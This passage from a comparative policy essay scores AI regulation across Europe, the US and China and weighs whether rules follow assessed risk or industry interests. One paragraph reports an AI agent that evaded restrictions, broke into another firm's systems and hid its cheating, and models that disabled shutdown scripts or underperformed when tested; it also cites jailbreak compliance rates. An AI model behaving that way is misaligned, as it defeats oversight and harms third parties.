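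Even after those dates, a high-risk system can stay on sale without meeting the duties if its type and model was on the market before the deadline and its design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could be exempt for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets the Commission reduce duties that existing product laws already cover, and it removes machinery from the Act's direct scope.

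The same regulation made the law on sexual deepfakes stricter. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Using any system for these purposes is also illegal.

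The duty to label AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, with official guidelines and a voluntary code on marking, as the law firm COBALT notes. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August.

The Trump administration took US policy the other way in January 2025, when it revoked the 2023 order and replaced it with one aimed at removing barriers to AI development (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence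 Innovation and Security*, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based only on their abilities in cyber operations. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, 2026).

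States filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it close to California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. One difference is that New York's financial regulator gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance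 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York also cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, so that a developer now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of $600 million.

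The last column of the next table places China beside the other two. It has no numbers because the score compares only two sides.

| Hazard | Europe, December 2026 | United States, December 2026 | Score | Reason | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control of frontier models | AI Act, Article 55 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025); New York RAISE Act (2025) | +1 (2) | Europe requires developers to reduce the risk; the states mainly require plans and reports | Hard to rank: checks before release, mostly on content |
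| Hiring discrimination | AI Act, high-risk duties (2024) | Illinois Human Rights Act amendment (2024) | +1 (2) | Europe regulates how makers build the tool; Illinois bans discriminatory use and requires notice | In between: data law limits automated decisions |
| Live facial recognition by police | AI Act ban with exceptions (2024) | Vermont moratorium (2020) | −1 (1) | Vermont's rule is broader but covers few people | Laxest |
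| Social scoring | AI Act ban (2024) | Texas ban (2025) | +1 (3) | Texas binds only government bodies | Laxest |
| Election deepfakes | AI Act labels (2024); Digital Services Act (2022) | Texas criminal ban (2019) | −1 (1) | A ban is stricter than a label, but courts may not uphold it | No comparable elections |
| Sexual deepfakes | AI Act ban on tools (2026) | Take It Down Act (2025) | +1 (1) | Europe bans the tool; the US punishes publication and makes platforms remove images | Strict: pornography is illegal |
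| Chatbots and minors | AI Act ban on exploiting age (2024); Italian AI law (2025) | California SB 243 (2025) | −1 (1) | California has specific duties for companion chatbots; Italy requires parental consent under 14 | Strict: drafted rules for human-like chatbots in 2025 |
| Unlabelled AI content | AI Act, Article 50 (2024) | California SB 942 (2024) | +1 (2) | California covers only large providers | Strict, and applied first |
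| Medical AI | AI Act duties on top of device law (2024) | FDA device review (1976) | +1 (1) | Europe adds duties, though the Commission may trim them | Near the US: review before sale |
| Self-driving cars | EU type approval (2022) | California permits (2012 law) | +1 (2) | As in 2023 | Near Europe: approval needed |
| Military AI | None; the AI Act excludes defence | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | −1 (1) | As in 2023 | No published binding rule |
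| Foreign acquisition of AI technology | Investment screening framework (2019) | Chip export controls (2022); outbound investment rule (2024) | −1 (2) | The US is still stricter, but it has loosened some chip controls | Near the US: export licences and security reviews of foreign investment |

Several of these scores could reasonably go the other way. The United States scores as stricter on facial recognition, even though Europe has the best-known ban in the world, because the method counts the strictest state, which has about 650,000 people. The score for election deepfakes is doubtful because a federal judge struck down two California laws on them in 2025, one on free-speech grounds, and the Texas ban might not survive a similar challenge.

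The score on frontier models is more certain. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, so its rules cover more models. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find. California requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, but largely lets them decide what the plan contains. The weight is 2 instead of 3 because the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old and nobody knows how it will use them.

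### The averages, and what they depend on

In the main version, the unweighted mean rose from −0.25 at the end of 2023 to +0.17 in December 2026, and the confidence-weighted mean rose from −0.22 to +0.19. By both measures, the United States was ahead overall at the first date and Europe was ahead at the second.

| Version | End of 2023, unweighted | End of 2023, weighted | December 2026, unweighted | December 2026, weighted |
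|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | −0.25 | −0.22 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| Federal and EU law only | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.44 |
| Application dates | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Catastrophic hazard alone | −1.00 | −0.67 | +1.00 | +0.67 |

These averages are imprecise. Changing one hazard from an American lead to a European one moves the unweighted mean by 0.17, which is Europe's entire lead in 2026. Even if the twelve hazards had been a random sample, the standard error would be about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for a hundred hazards. The choice of hazards matters just as much. Excluding military AI and foreign acquisition would raise Europe's 2026 lead to 0.40, and excluding social scoring and medical AI instead would reduce it to zero.

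Between the two dates, the scores for five hazards moved towards Europe, and the score for one, chatbots and minors, moved towards the United States. But all five of Europe's gains come from the AI Act or its 2026 amendment. Because the method counts hazards, it counts this one very broad law five times. The five gains are no more independent of each other than the four overlapping entries on genetic engineering in the original sample.

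The second version counts only federal law in the United States and, for symmetry, only EU-level law in Europe. Europe now leads at both dates on facial recognition, with weights of 2 and 3, and on election deepfakes, with weights of 1 and 2. The two sides now tie on sexual deepfakes in 2023, and Europe leads on chatbots and minors in 2026, with a weight of 1. The other scores and weights stay the same. Europe's lead in 2026 grows to 0.67, and the United States stays ahead only on military AI and foreign acquisition of technology.

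Prabhakar and colleagues recommend leaving state law out of a national score, or analysing it separately with a declared scope. That makes sense for facial recognition, because Vermont's moratorium doesn't protect people in Ohio, but much less sense for frontier models. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so SB 53 applies to them, and people everywhere get whatever protection it provides. A federal-only score therefore makes US regulation of the catastrophic hazard look lighter than it is.

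State law could also lose its importance quickly if Congress overrode it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of American rules to outlast November's midterm elections but considers a federal standard possible.

The third version of the scoring counts a law only once people have to obey it. The 2023 executive order no longer earns a point, because its reporting duties were not due until January 2024. In the 2026 scores, hiring and medical AI become ties because Europe's new duties for them have not started, and Europe's unweighted lead disappears.

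The unweighted mean depends on the date of the count. Europe's ban on tools for sexual deepfakes started to apply on 2 December 2026. A day earlier, the United States would have been ahead on that hazard, because its criminal offence and its rule on removing images were already in force. The mean would then have been −0.17, the same as at the end of 2023.

For the catastrophic hazard alone, the stricter rules on frontier models were first American and then European. Vogel thought this pattern was common, but only five of the original hundred risks showed it. Europe enacted its duties in 2024, and Washington revoked its own in 2025. If the rules are scored by when they applied, the change is smaller, from a tie to a European lead, because the American duties were not yet due at the end of 2023.

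Each side is strict on some hazards and lax on others in every version of the scoring that includes all twelve hazards. Europe's present lead on frontier models also holds, but it concerns one hazard and is weak evidence about AI rules in general. The scores do not support the claim that Europe is now stricter overall, which depends on ignoring the states or counting European duties that companies do not yet have to meet. The evidence for a shift towards Europe since 2023 is a little better because the averages rise in every version, but when rules are counted from their application dates, the unweighted rise depends on a ban that was only days old.

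### China, Britain, Japan and South Korea

China has no general AI law, but Prabhakar and colleagues describe a set of linked rules. Provisions from 2022 cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, and measures from 2023 cover generative AI services for the public. Providers have duties on training data and content. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, synthetic content has needed both a visible and a hidden label, a requirement that took effect eleven months before Europe's labelling duty. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI in January 2026.

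China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation technology to its catalogue of restricted exports, so companies need a licence to sell it abroad.

China is among the stricter of the three on what AI systems show the public, and the laxest on what the state may do with them. Its place on frontier models is harder to judge. A Chinese developer faces more official checks before a public launch than an American one, but those checks are mostly about content, so a model could pass them and still help somebody make a weapon.

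The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea cannot be ranked simply between Europe and America. Britain has no general AI statute and asks existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. It has a respected body for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no binding duty like California's. Its rules on some other hazards are firmer, and it made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in 2023. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, lets the government request information, issue guidance and name companies that do not comply, but not fine them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more like Europe's. It sets separate duties for high-impact uses and for high-performance models, which it defines partly by the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the old American order. But its fines are capped at 30 million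 won, roughly $20,000, so its penalties are far weaker than California's.

### Two comparisons that look past the three models

Two recent comparisons of AI policy use finer categories than the three into which it is often sorted: an American model built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. Both comparisons show weaknesses in using a single score for strictness.

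Prabhakar and colleagues compare the EU with seven countries: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assess all of each government's official instruments as of a fixed date and tie every judgement to a specific provision. They also score legal force separately from detail, because rules can be detailed without being binding. Singapore's voluntary frameworks, for example, give companies practical guidance on managing AI, including AI agents since January 2026, but companies that ignore them face no penalty. Japan has a statute with little coercion behind it. A single score of +1 or −1 combines legal force and detail without showing how the scorer weighed them.

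The score for frontier models has the same problem. It treats California's binding duty to publish a plan as stricter than America's voluntary scheme. That is right for a measure of what governments demand, but the voluntary scheme might give officials a closer look at a new model. Prabhakar and colleagues do not show whether officials learn more under one scheme than the other, because they assess what policies provide on paper, not enforcement or results. They also picked the eight jurisdictions for contrast, so their comparison cannot show how common any approach is.

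*How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, covers many more countries but looks at strategies instead of laws. Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest national AI strategy of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used the scores to measure the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. They also measured how much each text stresses practical delivery, such as data infrastructure and public services. They then grouped the countries by their full profiles and found four clusters.

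None of the clusters matches a familiar bloc. The United States shares one with Britain and Australia, but also with Brazil, Ethiopia and Sweden. France and Germany are in another, along with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. China's cluster includes India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore. The fourth is a small group, including Finland and the United Arab Emirates, whose strategies cover all eight themes only lightly.

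However, a country's AI strategy is a poor guide to its rules. Germany and Sweden fall in different clusters, yet companies in both must obey the same AI Act. Antoine and Chalmers also note that the United States would land elsewhere on their map if they had used its March 2026 legislative recommendations instead of its 2025 action plan. Their clusters show what governments want from AI, which could help explain the rules, since a government that counts on AI for growth has a reason to avoid strict ones.

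## The view that rules follow assessed risk

A government that counts on AI for growth may still base each of its rules on the size of the risk. If governments do this, their rules differ because the risk differs between countries, or because the same rule would achieve more in one country than in another.

### How one body of science can support different rules

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI's risks may show up differently across countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. A government can reasonably postpone rules on companion chatbots if few children in the country use them.

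Countries also start with different laws, so the same new rule can bring a larger benefit in one than in another. Suppose a rule saves an expected $1 billion a year in a country with no other protection. In a country where existing law already delivers three-quarters of that saving, the rule adds only $0.25 billion. If it costs $0.5 billion a year in both places, the first country should adopt it and the second should not, even if lobbying plays no part in either decision.

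China has no general AI statute, so counting only AI statutes may understate how much its officials worry about AI. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies and rely on existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws for the rest.

The form of the rules also suggests that governments are responding to a common problem. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have converged on risk regulation, which tries to prevent or reduce harm from a complex technology, usually before the harm happens. She sorts its tools into three groups. Bans, licences and supervised trials keep a technology off the market until somebody shows that it is safe enough. Assessment duties make developers look for risks and reduce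 them. Post-market measures, such as monitoring and revocable licences, deal with problems that arise later. Many of the scholars she reviews think lawsuits are poorly suited to AI because the systems are opaque and it is hard to prove who caused the harm.

Three years later the convergence was wider. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find that the EU, the United States and China all assume that officials or developers can assess a system's risk before release and match the obligations to it. The EU sorts uses of AI into four tiers. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, grades risks by a system's setting, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it (*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, 2026).

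But Kaminski's own evidence shows more agreement on vocabulary than on obligations. She compared five texts: the GDPR, the draft AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, a bill in Congress and a bill in Washington state. Only the GDPR was binding at the time. She also finds at least four kinds of risk regulation, from the heavily quantitative method that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s to the internal risk management that NIST recommends to companies. "Risk-based" can therefore describe either a duty backed by fines or a voluntary checklist. She thinks the version a country adopts depends on its institutions, its past crises and the party in power, which does not support the view that rules follow assessed risk.

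Differences in rules on catastrophic risk are also harder to explain by local circumstances. An engineered pandemic would not stop at the border of the country where it began, so Europe and the United States face much the same danger. But they differ in how much they can do about it. American law reaches most of the leading Western developers at home, while the EU mainly controls who may sell in its market. If rules followed assessed risk, the American rule should therefore be stricter, but as of December 2026 the European rule is. Strict rules cost more in the country that hosts the developers, which could explain the difference. However, much of that cost is lost profit, and a government that loosens its rules to avoid it is responding to economic interests as much as to risk.

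### What five official bodies list

If differences in rules come from differences in assessment, the assessments ought to differ. Five official or officially backed sources make a comparison possible.

Bengio and colleagues provide an international risk assessment. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. TC260 wrote China's framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

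| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | China (TC260) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical misuse | Yes: developers could not rule out that models help novices | Yes: a core subject of its tests | Yes: a stated priority | Yes, in the 2025 edition | Yes: systemic |
| Cyberattack | Yes: criminals and states already use AI | Yes: ability rising fast | Yes: a stated priority | Yes: could cause large incidents without warning | Yes: systemic |
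| Loss of control | Yes: beyond the systems of 2025, but they were improving | Yes: tests for early signs | Not among the priorities set in 2025 | Yes: calls for vigilance | Yes: systemic |
| Discrimination | No: outside the scope since 2026 | No: outside its remit since 2025 | No | Yes: one technical flaw among many | Not one of the four; the AI Act covers it elsewhere |
| Threats to political stability | In part: manipulation, documented but not widespread | In part: political persuasion | In part: propaganda in Chinese models | Yes: a central concern | In part: manipulation of large populations |

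The entries on seriousness do not share a scale. The British institute reports measurements, and found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from 10 percent in early 2024, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report of that name. The European code counts all four of its risks as systemic, so it does not rank them. Bengio and colleagues state that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but they used evidence published before December 2025, and developers have since surpassed the models it covered.

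The table's entry on China's view of biological and chemical weapons is based on the previous edition of the framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this edition covered the misuse of AI for such weapons but still concentrated on "information content risks", meaning what AI systems tell the public. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's regulator raised the combination of AI and biology again in September 2026.

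The lists are very similar on biological misuse and cyberattacks, and only the American body leaves out loss of control. Chinese-led and Western-led groups of experts also rank the risks similarly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by two Chinese researchers and one from Cambridge, treats criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish well-documented harms from uncertain but potentially severe ones. However, the more similar the assessments are, the less they can explain why the rules differ so much.

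### Where assessments and rules line up

The five bodies agree about the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the rules on them differ. The EU requires developers to reduce both risks. The voluntary US scheme covers only hacking ability, although CAISI gives biology equal prominence.

Britain is hard to explain on this view. Its institute is among the most experienced assessors, and it also runs the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues. France and Britain are about equally rich and equally exposed, and both nominated experts to the international panel. Yet a developer has binding safety duties if it sells a powerful model in France and none if it sells the model only in Britain. The best defence of the view is that Britain benefits from the European rule anyway. Developers that make a model safer to sell it in France usually release the safer version in Britain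 too, so a British copy of the rule would add little. Declining to copy the rule would then be a reasoned choice, though the British government has not published a calculation to that effect.

Assessments and rules match better on loss of control. The EU lists it as a risk and regulates it, while CAISI does not list it and US federal law does not require anyone to prevent it. Chinese officials name the risk but seem to think it remote, which would make light rules sensible even though the harm would be grave. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major think tank with links to the Chinese state accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

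China's assessment has also changed, and its rules have changed a little with it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* recounts that the first edition of the framework, in 2024, mentioned AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario. The 2026 edition makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles. In its preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that humans might lose control of its speed and direction. The framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to a Beijing law professor in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But China did introduce rules on AI agents in 2026, the same year its assessors published a separate risk framework for agents.

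The match between American rules and assessed risk looks weaker when the events are put in order. President Trump revoked the federal duties on frontier models in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Because the institute's remit was narrowed after the duties were revoked, the narrower remit can't have caused the revocation.

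Rules on discrimination do not fit the pattern at all. Four of the five bodies omit the subject or leave it to others, yet the EU has detailed duties for hiring software and Illinois bans its discriminatory use. This is only weak evidence against the view. Most of these bodies study the newest models, and leaving out discrimination does not mean they found biased hiring harmless. Legislators also had decades of evidence about discrimination from other sources.

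The closest match between assessed risk and rules is in China, over political stability. Officials there treat what AI tells the public as a leading danger, and China's rules on content are among the strictest in the world. Levy and Perl conclude that Chinese law classifies risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, while European law focuses on individual rights. The day before the 2026 framework appeared, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the Straits Times, describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. But when a ruling party lists threats to its own position and then regulates them, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to risk or protecting its interests. The internet regulator guided the risk assessment and also writes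 many of the rules, so the match between them is weak evidence that the assessment led to the rules.

### Who tells the assessors what to study

This problem also arises outside China. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, has argued for decades that societies differ in what they count as a risk and whose evidence they trust. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared biotechnology policy in Britain, Germany and the United States. American regulators mostly asked whether each finished product was safe, while British regulators thought the process of genetic modification itself needed scrutiny. Scientists in the two countries can therefore answer different questions honestly and support different rules. Kaminski cites another of Jasanoff's studies, *The Songlines of Risk*, to support the point that culture shapes how governments regulate risk.

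Recent changes in how official bodies treat discrimination as an AI risk support Jasanoff's view. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That summer the White House told NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk framework. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in 2025 but left it out in 2026 for a more practical reason: they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier and complement a new UN scientific panel with a broader remit. Discrimination thus disappeared from these official assessments within about a year, although no researcher had shown that algorithms had stopped discriminating.

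Rivalry between states also influences which risks governments assess. In 2025 CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. CAISI's numbers may be accurate, and a chip embargo could disrupt Chinese systems, but rivalry helps explain why each government's assessors identified a danger from the other country.

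Deciding how much risk to accept is a subtler political choice. Kaminski warns that risk regulation can present policy decisions as technical ones, and Levy and Perl show where this happens. In aviation, engineers must show that a safety-critical function such as flight control will fail no more than once in a billion hours. No major AI framework sets a comparable figure. When an official declares a model's risk acceptable, outsiders cannot check whether the official followed the assessment, because nobody has said what result would have been unacceptable.

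### How far shared tests constrain politics

Politics can influence what assessors test, but it has less influence over the result when others can repeat the test. If CAISI had exaggerated DeepSeek's weaknesses, a laboratory in Shanghai or Paris could have downloaded the same model, tried the same jailbreak and published a different number. Joint work makes such checks easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control assessment and secure facilities for evaluation in a shared research agenda. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results.

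An incident in July 2026 illustrates the constraint. During a cybersecurity exercise, an AI agent from OpenAI got round its restrictions, broke into another company's systems and tried to hide its cheating. The UN scientific panel reviewed the case in its first brief that September, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article from the Chinese broadcaster 青州广电. TC260 describes what appears to be the same event, without naming the company. It also lists models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test.

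The timing makes this more telling. That same week, as The Straits Times' columnist notes, China was dismissing American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Its technical experts still put the central evidence for those warnings into an official document, even though they had a political reason to leave it out.

Yet the shared evidence did not lead to a shared policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that countries jointly slow frontier AI development. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Beijing showed no interest in slowing down on Washington's terms, and quotes an analyst who said China treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability". That view concerns what China would lose by slowing down, so no test of a model could refute it.

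Tests also measure only part of what a risk assessment needs. They can establish a hazard, such as a model's ability to find software flaws, but not how many people will misuse it or how much damage they would do. The measurements themselves are also unreliable. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the wording of a harmful request changed whether leading models complied in 5 to 20 percent of cases. Few governments can check another government's assessments. The World Internet Conference's researchers examined 24 countries and found most of them fairly well organised on paper but weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

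### What would confirm the view

The strongest evidence for this view would be a rule that changed because an assessment changed, and the United States offers one possible example. The administration that had scrapped the federal duties later issued an order setting up its voluntary testing scheme. The scheme focused on AI systems' hacking ability, which assessors had found to be rising fast. If officials' records showed that new test results prompted the order, this would be good evidence that assessed risk can lead even a reluctant government to act.

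A government that follows assessed risk should also relax a rule when reassuring evidence comes in, and not otherwise. The EU's postponement of its rules for hiring software doesn't fit this pattern, because it reflected the EU's capacity to apply them and nobody had found that the software was safer than before.

If rules follow assessed risk, governments with similar exposure, similar existing law and the same risk assessment should regulate alike, whether or not they have AI companies to protect. Within each country, the strictest rules should cover the risks its own assessors consider most serious. Either comparison would be convincing only if assessors chose what to assess and governments published their acceptable level of risk before seeing the results.

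## The view that rules follow industry and national interests

On the interest-based view, a country's AI rules depend heavily on whether it has AI companies of its own to protect. Organised firms can press officials for the rules they want. A government can use a safety rule to shield domestic producers from foreign competitors. States competing for investment, a technological lead or military advantage may hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind.

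### Organised firms

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Firms organise more easily than scattered voters, who cannot hold a referendum on every measure and so leave decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Organised firms can influence those representatives.

Stigler thought the power to keep out new rivals was often worth more to an industry than cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

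Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers owned trucks and wanted high limits, while railways wanted low ones, especially where they carried freight over short distances and trucks could take their business. The limits for four-wheel trucks followed both interests. They were also higher in states with better roads, as they would be if officials wanted to prevent road damage. Together, farmers' interests, railways' interests and road quality explained half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The test therefore left room for the public interest to have influenced the limits too.

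Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added a second group, moral campaigners, to this account. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who profit when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same law on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

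This mechanism works poorly when an industry is divided or the public is paying attention. Stigler said that rules that really burden an industry are exceptional, but an anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine at his own university, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article.

### Home producers against foreign ones

Foreign companies have no votes, so a government that wants to protect home producers is likely to be strict on imports and lenient on home products. Europe may have been protecting its producers when it banned beef hormones. Its requirements for the most capable AI models may also be protectionist, since they fall mostly on American companies.

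But such a rule usually binds domestic producers too, and it can deprive domestic customers of a product they want. A rule that drove American models out of Europe would hurt the European banks and manufacturers that build on them. The foreign government can also retaliate.

Foreign companies also have a voice in the EU. Google has had 302 meetings with EU policymakers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to a Financial Times analysis that Andersen (2026) reports in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*. No single European company had as many. American technology companies also spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any single EU company (Kitson 2026, *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*).

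### States competing with each other

AI developers can choose where to build data centres and launch products, so a government that might lose them has a reason to keep its rules light. Military rivalry adds to this pressure. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes the United States and China as engaged in a "regulatory arms race" over AI. Governments competing in this way should adopt weaker rules than they would if each could count on the others to match its own.

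This explanation works less well where no single authority directs the AI race. Wu points out that American states, rather than the federal government, lead on AI regulation, and that local governments in China experiment with their own AI policies.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) model the competition as a game between governments and companies. Their summary starts with a single country, whose government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can respond to evasion with tougher enforcement or tolerate it, and a company can always leave the market.

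Each choice depends on the next. Suppose, for example, that complying with a rule costs a company $100 million a year, while evading it costs $30 million in legal work plus the risk of a $500 million fine.

| | Large market, weak enforcement | Large market, strong enforcement | Small market, strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before the rule | $1,000m | $1,000m | $90m |
| Yearly chance of a fine | 10% | 20% | 20% |
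| Profit if the company complies | $900m | $900m | −$10m |
| Expected profit if it evades | $920m | $870m | −$40m |
| Best choice | Evade | Comply | Leave |

A small country that properly enforces a rule on an AI product could lose access to it. A government that foresees this may decide not to make the rule, however seriously it takes the risk.

In the international version of the game, companies can also engage in regulatory arbitrage, exploiting differences between countries' rules by, for instance, moving operations to the most lenient country. Governments can resist by insisting on their own requirements, but then companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. Countries might keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, harmonise their rules by agreement, or each insist on a fully separate regime. Alternatively,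 one large market's rules might become the global standard.

Lancieri and colleagues predicted "strategic fragmentation", an outcome between the first scenario and the last. Governments would act independently where they think the stakes are highest, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate in small groups where they benefit from it. The researchers considered both a single global regime and worldwide adoption of the EU's rules unlikely in the short to medium term. They read President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a decisive move towards the interests of American industry, and expected it to attract companies and put pressure on stricter countries.

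Events since then fit these predictions only in part, because the rules are more similar than simple fragmentation would produce. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models when it postponed others, New York moved its frontier-model law closer to California's, and South Korea adopted an American computing threshold.

A deeper problem is that the model can fit almost any outcome. Lancieri and colleagues give three reasons why a country might not regulate AI: its government thinks the harm is small, companies have captured the government, or enforcement would cost too much. A government that thinks the harm is small may just be following its risk assessment, so the model also covers the rival explanation.

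### Why Europe and America split over modified crops

In the mid-1980s Western Europe and the United States had similar policies on biotechnology. By the early 2000s more than 50 genetically modified crop varieties were on the American market, where companies did not have to label them. The EU had approved very few, and its farmers grew almost none.

Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, attribute the split to how well each side's interest groups could organise and to the institutions they faced. The American case largely fits Stigler's theory. Biotechnology companies, farmers and food producers were united, the public was not especially worried, and a few central agencies made the decisions with little input from opponents.

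In Europe, producers disagreed over how strictly to regulate genetically modified crops. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, explains that campaigners concentrated on food processors and supermarkets, which were more exposed to angry customers than the biotechnology companies. Those businesses moved towards supporting stricter rules. Customers had little to lose by refusing the crops, which offered no improvement in quality and hardly any saving. By one estimate Bernauer cites, adopting them everywhere would have cut the price of maize by no more than 4.9 percent and of soybeans by 1.7 percent.

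The EU's structure then made its rules stricter. Member states could restrict genetically modified crops on their own, and about half had strong public support for doing so. The resulting patchwork of national rules threatened the EU's internal market in food. Governments that favoured the technology repeatedly accepted stricter rules because they thought a disrupted market would cost more than a strict common rule. Bernauer calls this "ratcheting up". In the United States, by contrast, three federal bodies held most of the power and states had little room to go further, an arrangement he calls "centralized laxity".

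Bernauer thinks American companies and officials were wrong to accuse Europe of protecting its farmers. Farmers did not drive the policy, and the split may have cost the EU more overall than it cost the United States. But the American losses fell on a small, well-organised group of biotechnology companies and exporting farmers, who had a strong incentive to call the policy protectionist. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel did find that the EU had kept an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003, and that several member states had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. So Europe's policy departed from assessed risk and hurt foreign producers, even though its own producers had not asked for it.

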